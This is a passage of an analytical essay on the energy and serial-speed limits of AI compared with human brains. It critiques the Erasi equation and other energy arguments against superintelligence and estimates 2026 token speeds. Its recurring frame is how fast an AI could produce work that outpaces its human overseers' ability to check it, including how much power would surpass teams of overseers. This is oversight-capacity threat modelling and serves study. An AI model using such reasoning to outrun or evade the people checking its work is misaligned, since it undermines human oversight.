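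The table applies these choices to the 500-word page, using two estimates for the model, 19.5 watt-hours (the unrounded figure from Ren and colleagues) and the more recent 0.7 watt-hours.

| What counts as the person's energy | Watts | Watt-hours per page | Compared with 19.5 Wh | Compared with 0.7 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 33 | 1.7 times | 49 times |
| Whole body | 100 | 170 | 8.5 times | 240 times |
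| Average US home electricity | 507 | 850 | 44 times | 1,200 times |
| Food system | 1,200 | 2,000 | 100 times | 2,900 times |
| All personal energy use | 6,666 | 11,000 | 570 times | 16,000 times |
| All personal energy use, charged to working hours | 28,000 | 47,000 | 2,400 times | 68,000 times |

Ren and colleagues defend counting all the energy a person uses, not only the calories used for typing. They argue that an employer in effect rents part of someone's life and pays a salary that supports all of it. This is a reasonable way to divide a society's energy use among the things it produces, but it doesn't show how much energy a model saves. If a model writes the page, the writer still eats, heats a home and perhaps drives to work.

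Food is the strongest case for counting more than the brain's own power use, because a brain can't run without it. A body uses about 100 watts, so the 1,200-watt food system uses about 12 joules for each joule the body uses. The brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy, so its share of the food system is 240 watts, more than the 190 watts of the illustrative AI stream. But a fair comparison would also count the fuel burned at the power station. If the station turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity, the stream needs 475 watts of fuel, about twice the brain's share. In direct power use, the stream draws 190 watts and the brain 20, so the stream draws nearly ten times as much. At 50 tokens per second, it also writes about 450 times as fast as the writer in the example.

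The comparison also depends on whether it includes training. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. In 30 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 245 times as much. But a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it has, while every person has to learn separately. Training energy per page therefore falls as people use the model more.

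### The comparison that matters for outthinking

Whole-person accounting is useful for estimating environmental impact, but misleading about how far an AI can outthink its overseers. It makes AI look efficient partly because Americans drive and fly a lot. If every overseer gave up their car, the AI would look less efficient by comparison, but it would produce just as much for them to check. The amount of human oversight available depends on how many people have the skills and how many hours they can work, not on food or electricity.

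The ratio of operations per joule can also overstate people's advantage, because a data centre can make up for less efficient chips by using more power. Even if a brain is 3,500 times as efficient as a chip, rather than 35 times, a machine that matched it would draw 70 kilowatts, and a one-gigawatt site could run about 14,000 of them. The ratio also doesn't show how many operations a task needs, and a model needs thousands of times fewer than a brain to write a page. The ratio is more useful as a hint that future hardware could be much more efficient, if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts.

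The electricity a data centre uses per task finished to a quality people would accept, including failed attempts, is the energy figure most relevant to whether an AI can outthink its overseers. Together with the power supply, it determines how much usable work an AI can produce in a day. It should be compared with the hours people need to check that work, rather than the energy they use. At 50 tokens per second, a single stream writes the 500-word page in about 13 seconds, so while a person spends 10 minutes checking one page, the number of unchecked pages grows by 44.

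## Test the claim that superintelligence needs more power than a country

Stiefel and Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, make the most detailed case that energy rules out superintelligence. In an early draft, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote that the energy use of present-day computing "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published paper, they call it highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures, but allow that new technology might change that.

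Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

**watts needed = watts per brain × relative inefficiency of computers × number of humans to surpass × margin of superiority**

They call this the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence, and invite readers to put in their own values. These are theirs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Watts per brain | 12 | Estimated energy use of a human brain |
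| Relative inefficiency | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A detailed simulation of brain tissue |
| Humans to surpass | 8 × 10⁹, or 1 | World population in 2022, or one person |
| Margin of superiority | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's |

For all of humanity, the equation gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. For one person, it gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times US generating capacity in February 2022 (1.2 × 10¹² watts). Stiefel and Coggan argue that under any reasonable assumptions, the requirement would be orders of magnitude above the energy use of a large industrial nation.

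Almost all of this comes from the inefficiency factor. If computers were as efficient as brains, the factor would be 1, and an AI with three times the combined brainpower of all 8 billion people would need 290 gigawatts, about a quarter of US capacity.

### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

The factor is based on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that simulates mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. Stiefel and Coggan scaled up its energy use in four steps:

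1. The project's supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. They put this at 9 × 10⁸ times the power of a 12-watt brain.
4. The computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than life. Multiplying by 30,000 to correct for this gives 2.7 × 10¹³.

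The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed figure. With the correct value, the power needed to surpass one person falls to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still 200 times US capacity.

More importantly, the two researchers accept that a machine could imitate what neurons do without simulating their biology in detail, and that this might improve efficiency a thousandfold. They say this would reduce the problem but not solve it. However, a thousandfold improvement would lower the corrected figure for one person to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. Even without the correction, it would be 970 gigawatts, still less than US capacity. On these numbers, a country could power a machine that surpasses a single person, but not one that surpasses all of humanity.

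The factor is so large mainly because the simulation performs so many operations. It ran at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10 million neurons. Scaling that up to a human brain at normal speed gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. This is within the workshop poll's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for emulating a whole brain, but it is about four million times the top of Carlsmith's range for matching what a brain can do, which is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

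The project's computer was also inefficient by today's standards, performing about 5 billion FLOP per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer at the time of the paper, performed 80 billion, and an H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion. The H100 figure is a little high for this comparison, because it is for 16-bit numbers and brain simulations usually need more precise ones.

Stiefel and Coggan call their factor a lower bound because the simulation leaves out much of what happens in real neurons, including the synaptic changes that underlie learning. Their reasoning is fair, but it applies only to the energy needed to copy a brain.

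### An earlier estimate of 10 terawatts

The 10-terawatt estimate mentioned at the start comes from *What, Me Worry?* by the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015). He estimated that computers were a trillion times less efficient than brains. The number of operations computers could perform per joule had been doubling about every three years, so he calculated that they would need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to catch up. He didn't explain how he arrived at 10 terawatts.

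In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University tried to reconstruct Krauss's estimate. Computers then used an average of about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most published estimates for a brain. A graphics chip drew about 100 watts, so by Krauss's estimate it could do only a hundred-billionth of what a mind does. Yet such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well.

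The 120-year timetable was also too slow. Sandberg cites a study in which the energy per operation halved every 1.57 years, which would shorten 120 years to 63. FLOP per joule rose about 80-fold between Nvidia's Titan X, a 2015 graphics chip he used as an example, and Rubin in 2026, partly because chips switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Over those 11 years, Krauss's rate would have given a 13-fold gain and the faster rate 130-fold.

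Sandberg's main objection applies equally to the Erasi equation. He writes that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that a machine needn't copy a brain. They agree that it needn't reproduce the biology, but argue that it must perform the same amount of computation as the brain. They compare this to an ox and a car, which work very differently but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance.

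The comparison fails because the amount of computation a task needs depends on the method. Sandberg points out that a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds. Simulating a millisecond of a single neuron's activity takes about 1,200 FLOP with the standard biophysical model, but only 13 with a simpler model by Izhikevich, which may reproduce the neuron's behaviour well enough.

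Physics sets a minimum power for thinking, but it is too low to rule out any machine that a company might build. Using a simple model of neurons, Sandberg estimates that a brain loses about 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, tens of billions of times less than a brain uses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

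Stiefel and Coggan also exclude "shortcuts" through clever programming, and don't count success in limited domains such as writing text. This makes their argument nearly circular. If a machine counts as intelligent only when it performs as much computation as a brain, an intelligent machine will always need that much computation, no matter what other machines can do with less.

The work AI systems did in 2026 is a better test. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists several examples. AI systems proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. They helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

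With a margin of 1, the Erasi equation gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts for a machine that only matches one person. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 1/320,000 of that. Even if one of these projects had used an entire site of that size, the equation's estimate for expert-level work of this kind would be hundreds of thousands of times too high.

An AI doesn't need every human ability to produce proofs and code faster than people can check them. This matters because the two researchers could reply that none of these systems has the full range. Genewein and colleagues agree that current models have clear weaknesses, for example in learning continually and planning reliably.

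### The equation with more realistic factors

The earlier comparison with an H100 gave more realistic inefficiency factors of 35 if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 3,500 if it performs 10¹⁷. The table keeps the 12-watt brain and the threefold margin, and changes only the inefficiency factor and the number of people. The row for 30,000 people is based on Genewein and colleagues, whose threshold for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts.

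| People to surpass threefold | Factor of 35 | Factor of 3,500 | Factor of 2.7 × 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 kilowatts | 126 kilowatts | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 126 megawatts | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| 30,000 | 38 megawatts | 3.8 gigawatts | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts |
| 8 billion | 10¹³ watts | 10¹⁵ watts | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |

These figures are illustrations, and the lowest ones are optimistic. Both new factors assume a 20-watt brain, so using 20 watts throughout would raise the results by two-thirds. They also assume chips run at peak speed. The server measurements described earlier imply a factor of 140 to 260 for a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, between the two columns. The first row ignores memory, so the power per copy would be this low only if many copies shared the same stored synapses.

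On these assumptions, a one-gigawatt site could still surpass a team of 1,000 overseers, using an eighth of its power even at the higher factor. The site would fall short only if the factor exceeded about 28,000, which would require a brain to perform about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, eight times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Genewein and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to work at least ten times as fast as the experts. If that takes ten times the power, surpassing 30,000 people would need 380 megawatts at the lower factor and 38 gigawatts at the higher one. No single site has 38 gigawatts, but it is only about 3% of US capacity.

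Energy could limit an AI that had to outthink all of humanity at once. Such an AI would need about eight times US capacity at a factor of 35, and about 800 times at 3,500. Heat would also become a problem. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the laws of thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. The 10¹⁵ watts in the table would release about 2 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air.

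Even this limit depends on the task. A model on a busy server uses about a fiftieth of the energy that a brain uses to write a page, so the factor for that task is about 0.02. At that rate, an AI using about 6 gigawatts could write three times as much as all 8 billion people writing constantly.

An AI's overseers are also a far smaller group than humanity. Stiefel and Coggan include all 8 billion people because people make progress collectively, although they acknowledge that a group's ability doesn't grow in proportion to its size. The rows for 1,000 and 30,000 people are the relevant ones for an AI that has to outthink a few thousand specialists.

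### Later arguments from energy

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, may never emerge. OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* summarises his reason as the physical limits of computation, including energy. Writing on a forum as tim_dettmers, he also argued that silicon can never match the brain's density of computation, because a chip that dense would overheat. A data centre avoids this problem by spreading its chips out, although signals then have further to travel.

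Dettmers debated Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed how hard it is to move data between memory and processors, while Fu argued that the industry could get much more out of its existing chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Both may be right, since slow data movement is one reason processors sit idle. They disagree about how much improvements in software and chip design can help.

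*But won't we run out of data*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that humans run on 100 watts, so there is no fundamental obstacle to general intelligence at that power. This is compatible with Stiefel and Coggan's view, since they accept that efficient superintelligence is possible in principle and doubt only that present-day semiconductors can achieve it.

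The essays *Brain Efficiency* and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argue more narrowly that the brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. If so, chips can't become a million times as efficient as brains, and a sudden leap to superintelligence is less likely. In the Erasi equation, this would keep the inefficiency factor from falling far below 1 for a machine that does as much computation as a brain. But at a factor of 1, surpassing 1,000 people threefold takes only 36 kilowatts.

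Critics also doubt that companies can build power plants and data centres fast enough. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a 100-gigawatt computing cluster could exist within six years. The article may be right, but an AI could outthink its overseers with far less power. Even at a factor of 3,500, 100 gigawatts would be enough for three times the thinking of about 800,000 people.

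The margin of superiority is harder to estimate. The Erasi equation assumes that tripling the superiority triples the computation. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post by Hippke, suggests that each small gain in intelligence might need far more power than the last. In the post's example, an AI with an intelligence score of 200 draws 1 kilowatt, and raising the score by a few points takes ten times as much power. A gigawatt data centre draws a million times as much as that AI, which is six such steps, so it might add only about 20 points. One commenter replied that an AI no smarter than the best humans would still be transformative if it ran 1,000 times faster. The same gigawatt could also run a million copies of the 200-point AI.

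## Find the top speed of one chain of thought and its cost in energy

A stream's serial speed depends on how long each forward pass takes. At 20 milliseconds per pass, a stream produces 50 tokens per second. To run 1,000 times as fast, it would need to finish each pass in 20 microseconds. A large data centre has enough power for such a stream, but more power doesn't shorten the pass.

### Why a pass takes as long as it does

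A language model is a stack of layers, often about 100 in a large model. Each layer takes the output of the layer before it and multiplies it by several large tables of weights, called matrices, so the multiplications have to happen in order. For each multiplication, the chips read weights from memory, do the arithmetic and, if several chips share the work, exchange partial results.

A chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but the steps in producing a token take far longer than one tick. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that reading from one of an A100's fast on-chip memories takes 200 to 350 ticks. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one that uses most of its arithmetic capacity. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, a model with 100 layers and two consecutive multiplications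 per layer takes 20 milliseconds per pass, so it produces 50 tokens per second.

At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, the same pass would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the stream would produce about 1,100 tokens per second. But the chips would do little arithmetic for the electricity they used. Two models of this trade-off between speed and energy efficiency give very different results.

### Steinhardt's rule: k² times the speed for k times the energy

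A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated that a company could run a pass *k*² times as fast by letting utilisation fall by a factor of *k*.

To see why, take one matrix multiplication spread over many chips. Each chip holds a square block of the matrix with *m* rows and *m* columns, and applies it to a batch of *b* streams. With 16-bit numbers, the chip has to do:

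- 2*m*²*b* arithmetic operations
- 2*m*² bytes of memory traffic for the weights, plus 4*mb* bytes for the inputs and outputs

If *m* and *b* grow together, arithmetic grows with the cube of their size but memory traffic grows only with the square, so large blocks and batches keep the arithmetic units busy. At the smallest efficient size, arithmetic and memory traffic take the same amount of time.

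If both *m* and *b* shrink by a factor of *k*, arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*³ and memory traffic by *k*². Memory traffic now takes longer than arithmetic, so it determines the step time, which falls to 1/*k*² of the original. The chip does 1/*k*³ of the original arithmetic in that time, so its utilisation is 1/*k*.

With *k* = 2, the stream runs four times as fast at half the utilisation. The blocks are a quarter of the size, so each matrix needs four times as many chips. Each group of chips also serves half as many streams, so serving the same number of streams takes eight times as many chips.

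If chips draw the same power however heavily they are used, energy per token rises by a factor of *k* and the power of each stream by a factor of *k*³. With *k* = 5, the illustrative 190-watt stream would run at 1,250 tokens per second instead of 50, use 18.5 joules per token instead of 3.7, and draw 23 kilowatts.

Steinhardt applied the analysis to A100 chips and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind with about 160 consecutive multiplications. He estimated that each pass would take 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens per second. The square rule leaves out the fixed delay in sending a message between chips, and he warned that this delay would eventually limit the speed.

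### Erdil's model: why the gains run out

Steinhardt's rule holds only up to a limit, and *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why companies don't sell much faster models than they do. Chips that share a multiplication have to add up their partial results and send every chip the total. This exchange, called an all-reduce, takes longer as more chips take part.

In Erdil's simplest version, the chips pass results around a ring, and each hop between neighbours takes about 1 microsecond. An all-reduce among *R* chips needs 2(*R* − 1) hops. If a group of *N* chips divides each matrix evenly in both directions, about √*N* of them take part in each all-reduce. A standard layer needs four all-reduces, so the time per token is:

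**time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + time for one chip to read all the weights ÷ N**

This assumes a batch small enough that the arithmetic takes no longer than reading the weights. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so some group size is fastest, even for a company that doesn't care about cost:

**fastest N = (time for one chip to read all the weights ÷ (layers × 4 × 1 microsecond))^(2/3)**

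The 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one chip would take 42 milliseconds to read them all. The model has 80 layers, and 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio of the two times is about 130, and raising it to the power of two-thirds gives about 26 chips.

| H100 chips | Exchanging results (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
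|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 156 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 82 |

Erdil gets 234 tokens per second for 26 chips, with slightly different rounding. Going from 26 chips to 400, 15 times as many, would make the stream almost three times slower.

This is about a sixth of the speed that Steinhardt estimated for a model of the same size on older chips. It is also closer to the speeds of commercial services. In Erdil's comparison, the fastest service for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips ran at about 150 tokens per second.

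Even 234 tokens per second is optimistic, because Nvidia's software adds a base delay of 6.8 microseconds to every all-reduce, and about 10 more each time the number of participating servers doubles. Llama 3 70B needs 320 all-reduces per token, so the base delay alone adds 2.2 milliseconds per token. With that delay, a stream couldn't exceed about 460 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory.

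### What Erdil's model implies for energy

The energy per token at top speed depends almost entirely on how many streams share the chips. If all 26 chips draw their full 700 watts, they draw 18 kilowatts together, so a single stream at 236 tokens per second would use 77 joules per token. In the simplest model, about 295 streams can share the chips before arithmetic slows them down, and each token then takes 0.26 joules. Arithmetic alone, at the chip's peak speed, would take 0.10 joules per token.

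So at full batches, the fastest possible stream uses only about three times the minimum energy per token. Erdil says this result is unrealistic because it ignores the time it takes to send the data in each exchange, which grows with the batch. In one example, a batch of 100 on a typical large model adds 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. Over 320 all-reduces, that adds about 5 milliseconds, which would more than double Llama's time per token.

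Companies that want fast streams therefore have to use smaller batches, and most of the extra energy of a fast stream comes from that.

### The square-root rule

Larger models are slower, but less so than their size suggests. In Erdil's model, the shortest time per token for a large model is roughly proportional to the number of layers to the power of two-thirds, times the number of parameters to the power of one-third. Designers usually make large models wider as well as deeper, so the number of layers grows only with about the fourth root of the number of parameters. Combining the two gives a simple rule:

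**shortest time per token ∝ √(number of parameters)**

Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this rule well. The shortest times were 4 milliseconds per token for the model with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Given the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger ones.

A model with 100 times as many parameters would therefore be about ten times slower and do 100 times as much arithmetic per token. If energy rises in proportion, each token takes 100 times as many joules, but each stream draws only ten times as many watts because it produces tokens more slowly. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, so it can have many more parameters at the same speed.

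The formula implies that halving the delay of each hop makes the fastest stream about 1.6 times as fast, while doubling the memory speed makes it only 1.26 times as fast. Some models run two parts of each layer side by side, which halves the number of exchanges and gives another factor of about 1.6.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

OpenAI sells several of its models at more than one speed. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* describes an intermediate option that is up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard.

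Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of fast memory built in. The weights stay on the wafers, and each token's intermediate results pass from one wafer to the next. This avoids most of the memory reading that slows down GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes.

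GPUs can also run large models faster than the Standard speed. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model, has an Ultrafast mode that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this mode runs at up to eight times the Standard speed, but gives no figure in tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic in the intermediate Fast mode. OpenAI expanded access to Ultrafast again when it released GPT-6.2 in November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

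Smaller models run several times faster on specialised chips. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives speeds of up to 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia's chip for running finished models. It also reports Cerebras's figure of 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B, which is nine to eleven times Erdil's maximum for a model of that size on H100s.

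The best speed figure for very large models is second-hand. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) contains two AI-written summaries of a Cerebras post. Both give 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a 3-trillion-parameter model on 59 wafers, and one identifies the model as Kimi K3.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | About 54 (implied) | OpenAI |
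| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 (median) | Vercel |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 on Cerebras | 1,000 to 2,000 | SnipVote |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras | 2,100 to 2,500 | Hart |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | Up to 3,431 | Hart |

Most of these are companies' own best figures, and ordinary users may get lower speeds. Some may also rely on speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Wrong guesses waste some arithmetic, but right ones let the large model produce several tokens per pass, so it can produce more tokens per second than it makes passes.

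A higher token speed shortens a whole task by a smaller factor, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools and other outside events. Er reports that Ultrafast finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as Standard, although it can produce tokens up to 14 times as fast. Task time also depends on the number of tokens used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so they could finish sooner even at the same token speed.

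### How much power a fast stream draws

None of these companies publishes the energy use of its fast modes, so prices are a possible but uncertain basis for estimating it. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in Standard mode and $300 in Ultrafast, six times as much.

Suppose a Standard stream runs at 50 tokens per second and uses 3.7 joules per token, and an Ultrafast stream runs at 300 tokens per second. If energy per token rose in line with price, each Ultrafast token would use 22 joules. The Ultrafast stream would then draw 6.7 kilowatts, 36 times the Standard stream's 190 watts, because it would produce six times as many tokens per second and use six times as much energy on each.

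But price is a poor guide to energy use, mainly because electricity makes up so little of the price. A million tokens at 3.7 joules each use about 1 kilowatt-hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 0.2% of the $50 price. OpenAI could change the price severalfold without any change in energy use.

The price list shows that prices can change without a matching change in energy use. Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. If price measured energy, each token would need twice as much energy from that date. Customers who agree to wait up to eight hours for GPT-6.2 Astra get 40% off the Standard rate, which probably reflects spare capacity more than lower energy use. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists fast mode at twice the Standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

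A sixfold price could still reflect a real cost if each token used six times as much chip time. Even then, the energy per token would probably rise less than sixfold. In Yang and Armour's single-request tests, a token that took 11 times the chip time used 6.6 times the energy. At that ratio, six times the chip time would take about 3.6 times the energy per token, and the 300-token stream would draw 4 kilowatts. Steinhardt's rule gives a lower figure of 2.7 kilowatts, because six times the speed corresponds to a *k* of about 2.4.

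Specialised chips may use more or less energy per token, depending on how many streams share them. SnipVote describes a Cerebras system that splits the model across 59 wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. A single stream would leave 58 wafers idle at any moment, so the operator fills them with other streams. Cerebras's earlier CS-3 system, which holds one wafer, draws up to about 23 kilowatts. If each of the newer wafers draws the same, all 59 would draw 1.4 megawatts. A single stream at 1,500 tokens per second would then use about 900 joules per token. With one stream per wafer, this would fall to about 15 joules, and with several per wafer it would fall further.

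One of the two summaries also claims that the system uses a fraction of the energy of a GPU cluster. The critique beside it says the original post doesn't make this comparison, so the claim isn't good evidence that wafers save energy.

A stream several times faster than normal therefore probably draws a few kilowatts, unless very many streams share the chips. That is far more than a brain's 20 watts, but about as much as an electric oven.

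### How fast people think

There is no agreed way to measure the speed of human thought in words. Speech is the easiest to time. In a review of language research, Rayner and Clifton (2009) put normal speech at 120 to 200 words per minute and skilled reading at 250 to 350. Inner speech is harder to time, but Korba, a psychologist, estimated that people think in clipped phrases at about 380 words per minute, equivalent to about 4,200 words per minute if the same thoughts were spelled out in full sentences.

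The table converts these rates into tokens and compares them with streams at 50 and 750 tokens per second. The first row uses the earlier assumption that a person takes 100 minutes to write a 500-word page.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | 50-token stream | 750-token stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a page | 5 | 0.11 | 450 times as fast | 6,750 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 14 times | 210 times |
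| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5 times | 110 times |
| Inner speech, clipped | 380 | 8.4 | 6 times | 89 times |
| Inner speech, in full | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5 times | 8 times |

How much faster an AI thinks than a person varies about 800-fold depending on which human activity is used for comparison. An ordinary AI stream is hundreds of times faster than a person writing, but only half as fast as inner speech spelled out in full. Reading speed is a useful upper limit for overseers, since they can't check text faster than they can read it. Keeping up with one ordinary stream would take about 7.5 people reading at 300 words per minute.

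Speed can also be measured in bits of information instead of words. In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist presses about ten keys per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of new information. A token has about four characters, so at 1 bit per character, a stream of 50 tokens per second produces about 200 bits per second, 20 times the human figure, and a stream of 750 tokens per second produces about 300 times the human figure. This measures how unpredictable the text is rather than whether it contains a good idea, so random letters would score higher than a proof.

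### Does tokens per second measure thinking speed?

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that total computation is a better measure of AI thinking than serial speed. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has enough computing power to run the leading models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The post concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

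Commenters raised several objections. One was the familiar point that another method might get the same results as a brain with far fewer operations. Another was that 50 tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, easily 100 times what a typical programmer writes. The commenter who calculated this conceded that models at the time could write little beyond routine code.

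The post's author replied that comparing speeds means little unless the work is equally good. A calculator does arithmetic much faster than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but few people would say that it thinks faster. A smaller model produces tokens faster than a larger one, usually at lower quality. Machines can also match human quality while working more slowly than humans. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the top players only if they had far more time.

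The most useful suggestion in the discussion was to compare the time that people and AIs take on the hardest tasks both can do. A model's speed then depends on its tokens per second, tokens per task and success rate. The author's point about quality is also weaker now, since by 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems and translating large programs. For tasks like these, generating tokens faster brings a good answer sooner.

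### How much faster streams could get

Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that today's speeds are far below the limit. The essay starts with a 2025 demonstration in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that time to about 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster.

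The suggested improvements work in different ways, and they have opposite effects on energy:

- Using fewer tokens. A programming language designed for AI could say the same thing in far fewer tokens, and training could shorten a model's reasoning. Both would save energy as well as time.
- Shrinking the model. Gwern imagines halving a model's size a dozen times, which makes it about 4,000 times smaller. By the square-root rule, it would run 64 times as fast, and each token would use a tiny fraction of the energy. The hard part is keeping the quality.
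- Building the weights directly into a chip's circuits. This would remove most of the memory reading, but the chip could then run only one model.
- Running chips at much higher clock speeds in a pool of coolant. This would use much more power for each operation.
- Running ten copies in parallel and picking the best answer. This could make a small, fast model as good as a larger one, for at least ten times the energy of a single copy.

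The case is plausible for short, well-defined tasks, but nobody has combined all these methods, and the 10-millisecond figure is a guess. Gwern doubts that anyone would need to write complicated programs that quickly. Speed would matter most in direct competition, such as high-frequency trading, where a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades.

In the discussion of clock speeds, one commenter made a more extreme proposal to give every connection in a model its own multiplier, as the brain does, and estimated that such a machine could run about a million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, it would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100. The post's author objected that a machine for a brain-sized model could be more than a kilometre across, so signals travelling at the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 steps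 per second. The commenter answered that designers could divide it into many chips that each work on a different layer. The author called the idea quite speculative.

In 2023, Steinhardt made a more modest forecast. He expected the large models of 2030 to run at about five times human speed, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. At the time, GPT-4 produced about 370 words per minute, close to Korba's figure of 380 for clipped inner speech. By Steinhardt's square rule, a company willing to pay five times as much per operation could raise the expected speed from five to 125 times human speed.

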